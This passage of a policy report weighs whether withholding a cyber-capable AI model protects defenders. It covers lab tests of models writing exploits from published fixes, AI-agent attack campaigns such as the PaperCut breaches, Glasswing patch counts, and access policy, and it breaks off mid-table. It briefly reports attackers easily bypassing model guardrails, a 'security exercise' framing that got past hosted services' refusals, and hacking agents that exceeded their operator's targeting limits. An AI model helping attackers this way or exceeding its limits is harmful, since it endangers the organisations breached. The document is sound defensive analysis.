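The test used 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but had no access to the internet or the bug reports. It first had to crash the old version but not the new one, to prove it had found the right flaw. Then it had to write an exploit that read a secret from a file the program should never be able to read.

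Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, produced 11 crashes and two exploits with its safeguards off. For these flaws, Mozilla took a median of 19 days to ship the new version after publishing the changed code.

Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. All 21 flaws tested let a user with few rights take full control of a machine. Mythos Preview wrote complete exploits for eight of them for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 could trigger 15 of the flaws but never gained full control. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those, and it took full control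 through one rated "unlikely".

Xiao and colleagues compared these times with the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart on day 11.

These success rates would be lower against real users. The Firefox test left out the rest of the browser and its protections, and the Windows exploits only help someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker also has to find victims and avoid detection.

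Epoch AI's test came closer to a real attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) ran the open-weight GLM-5.3 against the complete Firefox browser. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information available on release day. It produced working exploits for all six, at about $1,000 each, and the fastest took 12 hours. The exploits let a web page read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

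Two details make the result less alarming. A published fix was not enough to attack the most recent versions, and every attack on them also used a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October, and they expect the repair to make similar attacks harder. The $1,000 price also excludes the cost of getting the method to work. They spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, or at least $17,000 per version. A gang that reused its tools on each new version would gradually approach the lower price, but an amateur who wanted only one exploit could not get it for $1,000.

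The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. But the failure does show that the cost of attacking even similar programs with a model can differ a lot.

When the researchers described the task as a security exercise, none of the hosted services refused it either, including Z.ai's own.

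These two studies are the best evidence that a hold can delay something harmful. Mythos Preview could turn fixes into exploits when Anthropic announced it in April. Attackers could not download a model with comparable ability until late August, and in the meantime Opus 4.8 would have given them far fewer exploits. But Xiao and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. GPT-5.5 was also on general sale and might have done better than Opus 4.8, in which case the hold delayed attackers less than the comparison suggests.

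### A fix is also a hint

Open-source projects give attackers the earliest hints, because they often publish the changed code before users can install the new version.

Attackers may not even need to see the code. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, who found that his AI agents could find a flaw before the public fix was available, when he knew only roughly what it was about. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy used Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are available to anyone. The programmer Simon Willison took this as a sign that open-source embargoes, in which the people who know about a flaw keep it secret until the fix is ready, may no longer work. Madhavapeddy's experience is only one case, and a maintainer knows better than a stranger where to point the agents. But an embargo on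 a widely used program can involve dozens of people, any of whom might leak a hint.

This creates a problem for vetted access, which is meant to produce more fixes, because each published fix protects the people who install it but also helps attackers find those who haven't. A hospital that updates twice a year could be less safe than if nobody had looked for the flaw, at least until attackers would have found it themselves.

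Withholding Mythos Preview from the public reduces the risk that attackers will turn published fixes into exploits. In the Firefox test, an attacker with Opus 4.8 could have turned two of the 18 fixes into exploits, compared with eight for an attacker with Mythos Preview. While attackers had only the weaker model, defenders could publish fixes at less risk to people who were slow to install them. GLM-5.3 removed much of that protection, while defenders continued to publish fixes.

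### One hacker and 395 organisations

The maker of PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing, published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. Four days later, a hacker who probably speaks Russian began building an attack, according to GreyNoise, a security firm that uses a network of decoy computers to study attackers.

The hacker used Codex, OpenAI's program for letting a language model run commands and edit files, but connected it to a model from DeepSeek. The AI agents compared the old and new versions of PaperCut, wrote exploits and tested them on a practice network. They broke into their first victim, in Australia, just under four hours after starting, and took control of its whole network about two hours later.

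The next morning the hacker ran hundreds of agents in parallel. The agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of the following day they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

| How far the agents got | Victims |
|---|---|
| Broke into PaperCut | 440 |
| Collected login details | 280 |
| Collected deeper system secrets | 147 |
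| Controlled the whole network | 12 |

Good defences account for part of the drop from 440 to 12. A filter run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked at least one attack. But the hacker also left many victims alone for days after the first break-in, even though the agents needed only between five minutes and about two and a half hours in the networks they did take over. The hacker may therefore have had too many victims to handle, and a buyer or accomplice could have done much more with the same access. GreyNoise does not know whether the hacker meant to sell the access or use it for theft or ransomware.

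The agents also attacked organisations in countries they were supposed to avoid. The hacker had listed 28 such countries, including China, Brazil and South Africa, yet all three had victims. GreyNoise could not explain why. An amateur who runs hundreds of agents may do damage he does not intend or notice.

AI helped the hacker organise the break-ins as well as write the code. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which draws on the project files the hacker left behind, describes a system that tracked finished work, obstacles and next steps across sessions. Keeping hundreds of break-ins organised would once have taken a team.

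The campaign is strong evidence that AI adds scale to attacks, but weaker evidence for holding back the best models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI tested that summer, was only about as good at short hacking tasks as closed models from the previous autumn. If the hacker used it or a similar model, holding back Mythos could not have prevented the attack. Installing the update within four days would have prevented it, but few schools have staff who can update everything that quickly. Nearly half the victims were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base.

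### How much skill does an attacker still need?

The best evidence that AI can replace skill is the Ethiopian beginner cited by Uren, who broke into at least 14 companies. Claude researched exposed services, wrote his exploits and checked whether it had got in, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). His records survived because he used someone else's hacked server as his base, and the server's owner copied his working files before cleaning the machine and gave them to the researchers, according to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*.

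Another lone hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. The research firm Gambit Security found that the hacker had used Claude Code and GPT-4.1, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*. Both were publicly available, and GPT-4.1 was far from the best model of the time.

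Larger collections of records suggest that most beginners do less well. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied prompt logs and other traces that hackers had accidentally left exposed. Novices could create malicious tools, but with limited capability and success, while advanced users built tools the researchers called "astonishing". Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers at every level relied mostly on closed models and easily got around the guardrails.

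Advanced users may build tools like one found by Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. Its owner ran DeepSeek inside an open-source agent program and added custom modules for finding and attacking targets. DeepSeek then wrote the code, assessed flaws and helped choose the victims. A beginner could copy such a system if somebody shared it, so the gap between beginners and advanced users may not last.

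All these records come from people who were careless with their files, so the most careful attackers are probably missing. The records may also overrepresent closed models, because researchers are less likely to find logs from a model that someone runs on a private machine. Check Point Research found users of criminal forums advising each other to run open-source models themselves so that no company could watch them.

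With those reservations, the evidence suggests that people with some skill currently gain the most. The PaperCut hacker had been attacking other companies' equipment since early July and knew how to set up a practice network, then reached hundreds of organisations in two days. That fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a capability but could not have created it. The beginner with 14 victims shows that the zone now includes less skilled people, though one success among an unknown number of failures can't show how much skill is still needed.

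### PHP2Shell

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, caused a much larger scare in October 2026. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) counts them among the flaws that AI discovered.

PHP's developers planned to release the fix on 21 October and keep the details secret until then, but the details leaked. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account by Amazon's CJ Moses that an Amazon decoy server recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October. The attempt came through an anonymising network, and Amazon could not tell how the sender had learned of the flaws. More attempts followed in the early hours of 21 October, apparently from several groups. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that one of the security firm's decoys received a request resembling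 an exploit about 16 hours before the fix. Neither company could show that the attempts would have worked on a real server.

The attempts soon multiplied. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reported evidence of large-scale exploitation. On the same day, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. A failed attempt takes almost no effort to send, so both reports can be right, and the number of attempts is a poor measure of harm.

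The first confirmed successful attack was against a decoy run by Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reports that GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October. Mass exploitation does not seem to have followed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described the situation in late October, and on 3 December Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted.

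The flaws turned out to be hard to use. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist who explained them on the video channel Computerphile, said that an exploit could work on a quiet test server but tended to fail on a busy one, where other visitors' requests kept changing the conditions it needed. The security firm Wiz found no public exploit that worked against any target, though some of its partners had private ones that worked against a variety of targets. The emergency response probably also helped. Japanese banks went offline, and large hosting companies such as DreamHost updated their whole networks. Nobody can say how many attacks would have succeeded if they had waited.

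The most serious known use of PHP2Shell was by a skilled group. The security company Dream reported a campaign that took place mostly on 23 and 24 October and broke into 24 firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network. The attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed the list to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. On 22 of the 24, they only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

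Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese actor because of the language, hacking tools and AI models involved. The attackers had used DeepSeek and Kimi and installed Claude Code. Anyone can use those models, so they are weak evidence of nationality. But the security researcher Marcus Hutchins also thought the report described a known Chinese group. The exploit was not public, and its makers had adapted it to that type of firewall.

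A PaperCut exploit that worked once worked on hundreds of similar installations, so a single hacker with many agents could use it against all of them. PHP2Shell affected far more machines, but each type of target needed its own version of the exploit, and most of the benefit went to people who could build one. If models can eventually adapt the exploit without expert help, a flaw like PHP2Shell could lead to attacks at least as large as the PaperCut campaign.

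### Are attacks coming sooner?

Several cases from 2026 suggest that defenders have less time after a warning than they used to. The security site rfxn followed a flaw in cPanel, which hosting companies use to manage websites. The security firm watchTowr published working exploit code 27 hours after cPanel's first notice, and ordinary criminals began using the flaw soon after. In July, WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, published a security fix. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports that attackers were probing ELLIO's decoys by the next morning and that mass exploitation followed in under 48 hours.

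| Software | Year | What happened | Time after the warning or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2017 | WannaCry attack | 59 days |
| Citrix | 2023 | Public exploit code | About 2 weeks |
| cPanel | 2026 | Public exploit code | 27 hours |
| WordPress | 2026 | Mass exploitation | Under 48 hours |
| PaperCut | 2026 | First known break-in | 4 days |
| PHP | 2026 | First known attempt | 4 days before the fix |

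The table can't establish a trend, because people write about fast attacks but rarely about flaws that nobody exploited. In a more systematic analysis in 2020, the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The other nine took less than a month, so quick attacks are not new. The table also doesn't show what caused any change in speed. AI clearly helped the PaperCut hacker, but human researchers may have done most of the work on cPanel, and the PHP attackers had a leak to work from.

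The commenter on Schneier's post traces the figure of minus seven days that Perlroth quoted to M-Trends, Mandiant's annual report. The figure doesn't measure how quickly attackers turn fixes into exploits. A few zero-days used for months before anyone noticed could pull the mean below zero even if attackers exploited most flaws only after the fix. The laboratory tests measure the time from fix to exploit more directly, and for some flaws it was a matter of hours. Browser makers have responded by shipping updates weekly, but the 48 hours that Ament and colleagues allowed GLM-5.3 would still fit between two updates.

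### Has the total harm risen?

We can't tell the overall balance between attack and defence from these cases, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about it. Investigators chose the cases because AI was involved, and some of the victims might have been hacked even without it. Defenders also used AI to remove thousands of flaws over the same months, and nobody reports the attacks this prevented.

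The evidence on cost and speed is firmer. A complete Windows exploit cost about $2,000 in a laboratory, and one person could attack hundreds of organisations in two days. Such changes would normally lead to more attacks, unless the number of usable flaws fell just as quickly. They matter most for organisations that update slowly and have little money, such as the schools in the PaperCut campaign.

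Almost all of the attackers used models that anyone could buy or download, so critics can fairly conclude that holding back Mythos did not spare the victims in these cases. But the cases don't show what the same attackers would have done with a stronger model. The group that attacked the firewalls had to combine PHP2Shell with a second exploit to take full control. In June, Mythos Preview could write exploits of that general kind for Windows, but Opus 4.8 could not. A less skilled group that got into a machine but lacked the second exploit would have gained a great deal from an early release of Mythos.

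## Do defenders use the extra time to fix their software?

A head start protects people only if fixes are installed on their machines. The best-documented test is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and also ran the model on open-source software. Companies with their own programmers fixed a great deal within weeks, while volunteers fixed far less. There is little public data on how many fixes reached users.

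### The count in May

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, about six weeks after it announced the model. It had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, real | 1,587 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
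| Of those, patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report. They found that 91% of the flaws were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. The model had overrated almost a third of the real ones. The 530 reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked.

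Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the 90 days its disclosure policy allows had not yet passed. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic may have missed those fixes. And maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably covers only the flaws patched so far and leaves out those that take longer.

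The slowest stage in May was checking the flaws, before maintainers were involved. Nobody had yet checked 4,450 of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. Maintainers were also slow to fix flaws, and had patched only 14% of the serious ones they knew about. They seem to have fixed serious flaws first. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced, which leaves about 22 patches for more than 1,000 less serious flaws.

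### What had changed by November

Anthropic (2026) last updated its public dashboard on 2 November. The table compares the figures from that update with Anthropic's figures from 22 May, for flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
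| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%. But each week Anthropic was sending about 150 reports and maintainers were releasing about 23 fixes, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled to nearly 4,500.

Anthropic's first reason for the low number of fixes in May, that it was still early, only partly explains why so few reported flaws have been fixed. Even if all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them after more than five months. Some of the remaining reports may have been false alarms, because nobody had checked most of the 1,596, and Anthropic's count may still leave out some fixes.

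Checking also remained slow, and Anthropic still calls it the rate-limiting step. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through that route. They may have received reports of some of the others directly. Anthropic says that many more flaws are real but that it lacks the capacity to report them yet.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a much harsher conclusion from the same data. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 217 fixes in total and only 15 since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while the figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. By that broader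 measure, VulnCheck's own September article gave 421, so maintainers had added about 200 fixes in two months. The broader count is more useful here, because a fix protects users even if the maintainer never answered the report. On either count, though, Garrity is right that flaws are being found faster than maintainers are fixing them.

He also found that the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in those two months. He argues that the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw and fix it first. An attacker could also find it during that wait.

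The September figure is the best measure of what the head start had achieved for open-source software by the time it ended in late August, when GLM-5.3's weights were released. By early September, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 26,153 candidate flaws in open-source code, and maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of them. Many candidates were minor, and an attacker with GLM-5.3 would not find all the same flaws, but most were still unpatched when criminals got a comparable tool.

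### Companies that fix their own code

The dashboard leaves out a large part of Glasswing. As Cornelißen points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without any entry on Anthropic's dashboard. Partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in about the first month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones, and judged that the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. Anthropic has not published how many of these flaws the partners fixed, but they appear to have fixed many. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

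Mozilla's case is clearer, because it fixed the 271 flaws it found with Mythos Preview in a single release of Firefox. It employs programmers who know the code and can decide what goes into the next version.

Firms also made progress without Mythos Preview. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, went on sale to businesses that spring. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic says the totals differ because the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and a confidential reporting process.

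The comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many firms took part. But it suggests that a defender with paid staff and control over its code can fix many flaws with a slightly older model. Holding back Mythos Preview did not prevent that work.

### Volunteers and their queues

Most open-source projects have no such staff. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, says that the people who assess reports, write fixes and ship releases are mostly unpaid. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

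Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data that many other products contain. In May he described receiving five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos. After hours of checking, his team was left with one low-severity flaw, Cornelißen reports. According to VulnCheck, the team later received a batch of 34 reports, since published, and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

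Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity security flaws only in public. This spares the maintainers a confidential process for each minor bug, but attackers can read the reports before a fix exists. That is probably a fair trade if the person reporting the flaw has judged its severity correctly.

Anthropic lacked enough people to check the vulnerabilities its model found, so it launched a service that sends unchecked reports directly to open-source projects that opt in. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October but had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. It may help those projects, but maintainers must check the reports themselves,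 so it does little for a project that is already behind.

Volunteers fix much more when somebody else does the preliminary work. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service, KIberschutz, which checks each flaw and includes a demonstration that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of those flaws now have fixes. He has an interest in that comparison, and 15 projects are easier to look after than 680. But OpenAI's programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, works similarly. OpenAI says engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every issue by hand before a maintainer saw it. They removed duplicates, corrected severity ratings and wrote patches in the form each project preferred, and the maintainers decided what to accept. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library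 for web connections, fixed their issues almost immediately.

Larger groups have tried to do the same for many projects at once. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies that merges duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. It is not clear how many of those patches the projects had accepted. Poireault's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, had fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project by October.

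### Getting the fix installed

A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, and Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show how widely people have installed the patches. Companies that use Windows Autopatch can update most of their machines within 11 days, but many organisations are slower. The PaperCut hacker found hundreds of installations open to attack several days after the maker's warning.

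The programming blog jyn.dev argues that deploying a fix is now harder than writing one. An operator of critical equipment may have to visit each site, or update a few machines at a time to keep the service running. In the blog's example, a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012 gains nothing from a fix to the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system).

Some equipment will never get a fix, because its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business. Owners can disconnect it, restrict network access to it, or replace it. None of these steps requires a stronger AI model, and replacement can take years, so a six-month hold makes little difference for this equipment. A model may help where the owner still has the source code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) suggests using Mythos Preview to rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages, which rule out many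 common flaws. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* predicts that such models will do worst on industrial controls, medical devices and older embedded systems, because their training data includes less code of that kind. An attacker who knows the equipment well could make up for that weakness.

Kernel maintainers have also dealt with old code by deleting it. TechSpot reports that they removed a batch of old drivers, along with everything that supported ISDN, a digital telephone standard, after a rise in AI bug reports. Deleting code takes less work than repairing it and prevents attackers from exploiting that code in later versions, but it does not protect devices that still run an old kernel.

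Organisations that can't update at once can still get some protection if their suppliers know about a flaw early. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports two months of coordination with maintainers, researchers and security companies on the response to the PHP flaws. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, and firms such as Cloudflare and Wiz prepared protections that could block attacks on servers still running the old version. The leak in October reduced the time for preparation, but much of the work was done by then. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) calls the fixes "only the beginning" and asks policymakers for sustained investment in shared software.

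The worked example gave defenders four months to fix their software, which looks like more than enough for Mozilla but too little for many volunteer projects and the people who rely on them. Suppose a slow group needs ten months, and criminals get an equivalent model at month 5. Immediate release would expose that group to criminals for ten months. Early access would cut this to five months, even though the group would finish long after the hold ended. With a six-month total hold and no preparation, the group would be exposed for 11 months.

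### Would a stronger model help?

Supporters and critics of delay both cite the backlog of unresolved vulnerability reports. Supporters can argue that if defenders are limited by how fast they can fix flaws, a stronger model helps them little. Maintainers already have thousands of reports they haven't dealt with, and public models can produce more. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding known vulnerabilities, the best scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. On this view, a project that can't fix the flaws it already knows about loses almost nothing by waiting six months for a better way to find more.

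That is persuasive for curl and projects like it, but less so for the software that attackers want most, because a full queue may not contain the flaw an attacker will use. In *A thousand fewer paths to root*, discussed below, OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. A maintainer with only a weaker model could fix everything in the queue and still miss a flaw that the attacker's model can find. A stronger model can also help rank the flaws in the queue by writing working exploits, which show that a flaw is dangerous more convincingly than a severity rating does.

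Critics reply that models can do the work causing the bottleneck. If a model can verify a flaw, write the fix and test it, withholding the model keeps the queue long. At Anthropic's rate of reporting, maintainers would have to release fixes six or seven times as fast to stop the queue from growing. They are unlikely to find six times as many volunteers, so most of the increase would have to come from automation or better-prepared reports.

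The critics' argument depends on how much better the withheld model is than public ones at fixing flaws. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, but Anthropic has not published how its patches compare with those of Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Claude Security's 2,100 fixes show that public models can do at least the easier part of this work. If public models write fixes nearly as well as Mythos Preview, holding it back does little to prolong the bottleneck, even if it slows the search for new flaws.

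### Fixes written by AI

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, gave an early indication that machines could both find and fix software flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs for flaws and patched them without human help. They found 54 of the flaws DARPA had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Patches for planted flaws are easier to judge than patches for real ones, because the organisers know what each flaw is and can test whether the patch removes it. A maintainer also has to decide whether a patch fits the project and whether she can maintain it for years. Trail of Bits, which came second, still had engineers review everything by hand when it joined OpenAI's programme the following year.

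OpenAI went much further with the Linux kernel. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from 4 November 2026, describes a system in which groups of AI agents look for suspicious code and analyse it. The system then validates each flaw, works out whether an attacker could exploit it, and writes a patch. In one run, which cost $1.2 million, it did this for 948 flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and notes that OpenAI used an unreleased model.

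This is the best evidence for the critics' side. A model that the public could not use found hundreds of confirmed flaws and proposed a fix for each, which is much closer to what a maintainer needs than a report of the flaw alone. OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly to patch them. But the same run produced 948 working ways to take over a Linux machine, so anyone given the model for its patches could also have used it for attacks. The result supports giving such a model to defenders early, or running it on their behalf, more than it supports releasing it to everyone.

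Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that Torvalds, the Linux kernel's lead developer, credited AI fixes with much of the latest version. In the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, AI fixes outnumbered AI bug reports. Torvalds thinks the flood of reports may be settling. But the kernel is unusual in having many experienced developers. Most open-source projects have few resources, and AI-written "fixes" have been a burden to them too.

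Somebody still has to approve each patch a model writes. According to jyn.dev, models write good patches if developers give them structured instructions, make them review their own work repeatedly, and have them test each fix before a person looks at it. This should reduce the time a reviewer spends on each patch. But removing the reviewer would create a new risk, because a careless or malicious patch in a widely used library would reach everyone who installs the update.

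On the evidence so far, the answer depends on the defender. A company with its own security staff can quickly turn a stronger model into fixes, so it would lose a good deal under a total hold. A volunteer with 50 unread reports gains more if someone else runs the model and sends her a few tested patches.

### Did the changes need a hold?

Defenders changed a good deal during 2026, but they could have made some of the changes after a warning alone. Browser updates are the clearest case. Google began releasing weekly security updates for Chrome in 2023, before anyone had withheld a cyber-capable model, and by the autumn of 2026 Mozilla was also updating Firefox about once a week. To change their schedules, the companies needed only a reason to believe that attackers would turn fixes into exploits faster, not Mythos Preview itself. Many of the improvements at python.org, where Trail of Bits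 helped add automated checks to the process for releasing new versions of Python, didn't require the model either.

The unusually large patch releases from Glasswing partners, by contrast, probably reflect flaws that the partners found with the model. A warning could have led Palo Alto Networks to look harder for flaws, but it wouldn't have shown the company where to look. Public models would have found some of the same flaws, but Mozilla's results with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview suggest that they would have missed many others.

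Helping volunteers depended more on money and organisation than on the model, and much of the help came late. Athena appeared in late June, more than halfway through the period between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security on 21 August, shortly before that period ended, and the company's scanning service for open-source projects followed in October. Anthropic and its partners could have set all of this up before April if they had expected the flood of reports, as Toner's argument for earlier forecasting would suggest.

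Withholding the model may also have made the warning more believable. Schneier on Security described this as evidence of seriousness, since a company that refuses to sell its best product gives up revenue, but Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was an overhyped marketing campaign. Organisations that had used the model did not have to rely on Anthropic's word, because they had lists of flaws in their own code.

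The warning alone would not have given anyone time to act on those lists. If Anthropic had released the model the same day, attackers could have started using it to search Firefox, Windows and Linux for flaws while vendors were still deciding which ones to fix first.

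## Can defenders be given the model first?

The critics' case is strongest when holding back a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. Developers can avoid this through vetted access, which gives chosen defenders the model early, or safeguarded release, which gives everyone the model with filters. In 2026 these worked well for large software companies, but many smaller defenders could not use a Mythos-class model for exploit work until after criminals could download a comparable one.

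### Differential access

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for deliberately giving defenders better access to an AI system's hacking abilities than attackers get. The more dangerous the model is, the more the developer restricts access. For a weak model, the developer promotes access by letting anyone use it and perhaps paying defenders to adopt it. For a stronger one, the developer manages access so that verified users can do more than the public. For the most dangerous models, the developer denies access by default and admits only a few defenders.

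Denial by default suits a model that gives a poorly equipped hacker the abilities of a state, or that exploits flaws faster than software makers can fix them after a private warning. Mythos Preview comes close to that description, since engineers with no security training got working exploits from it.

Even then, some defenders should have the model. If none do, an "offensive overhang" can build up, in which states and well-funded projects keep improving their tools while defenders fall behind. If one of those projects attacks, or a thief steals its model, defenders face abilities they have had no chance to test their systems against. This is a more general form of the worry about China in the open letter, and it corresponds to the total hold without preparation in the worked example.

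A developer can decide how strictly to limit access by grading the model's hacking skill from zero (none) to six (that of a well-resourced state). A model that scores two at one kind of task and five at another is graded five. The developer then judges possible users by how much depends on them and by how well they could protect and use the model. Microsoft rates highly on both. A water utility matters a great deal but may have nobody who can run the model, so it needs people and finished tools more than access to the model. An independent researcher is skilled but less critical, and comes after the other two under this scheme.

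### Who got Mythos, and when

Glasswing began with a policy close to denial by default. Its outside launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Cisco, Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than the public dates suggest.

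Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. They agreed to share with each other what they learned, as far as they could.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose them mainly for the number of people a major attack on them could affect, which it estimated at over 100 million for most of them. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic said in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were therefore at most about one in a thousand of that group.

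A week later Anthropic split its next model into the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5's filters blocked dual-use security work, which helps both attackers and defenders. Under the current rules for Anthropic's public models, anyone can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but proving that a flaw is exploitable may trigger a block. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the public safeguards as conservative and says they "block most cyber work".

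In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's results without access to the model. Business customers could have it scan their code through Claude Security, which returned a list of flaws with suggested fixes but gave them no way to ask for an exploit. A person had to approve every patch. Anthropic reasoned that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. But a list of unfixed flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the arrangement is safe only if customers scan their own code, which is hard to check when the code is open source.

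| Who | What they could use | From |
|---|---|---|
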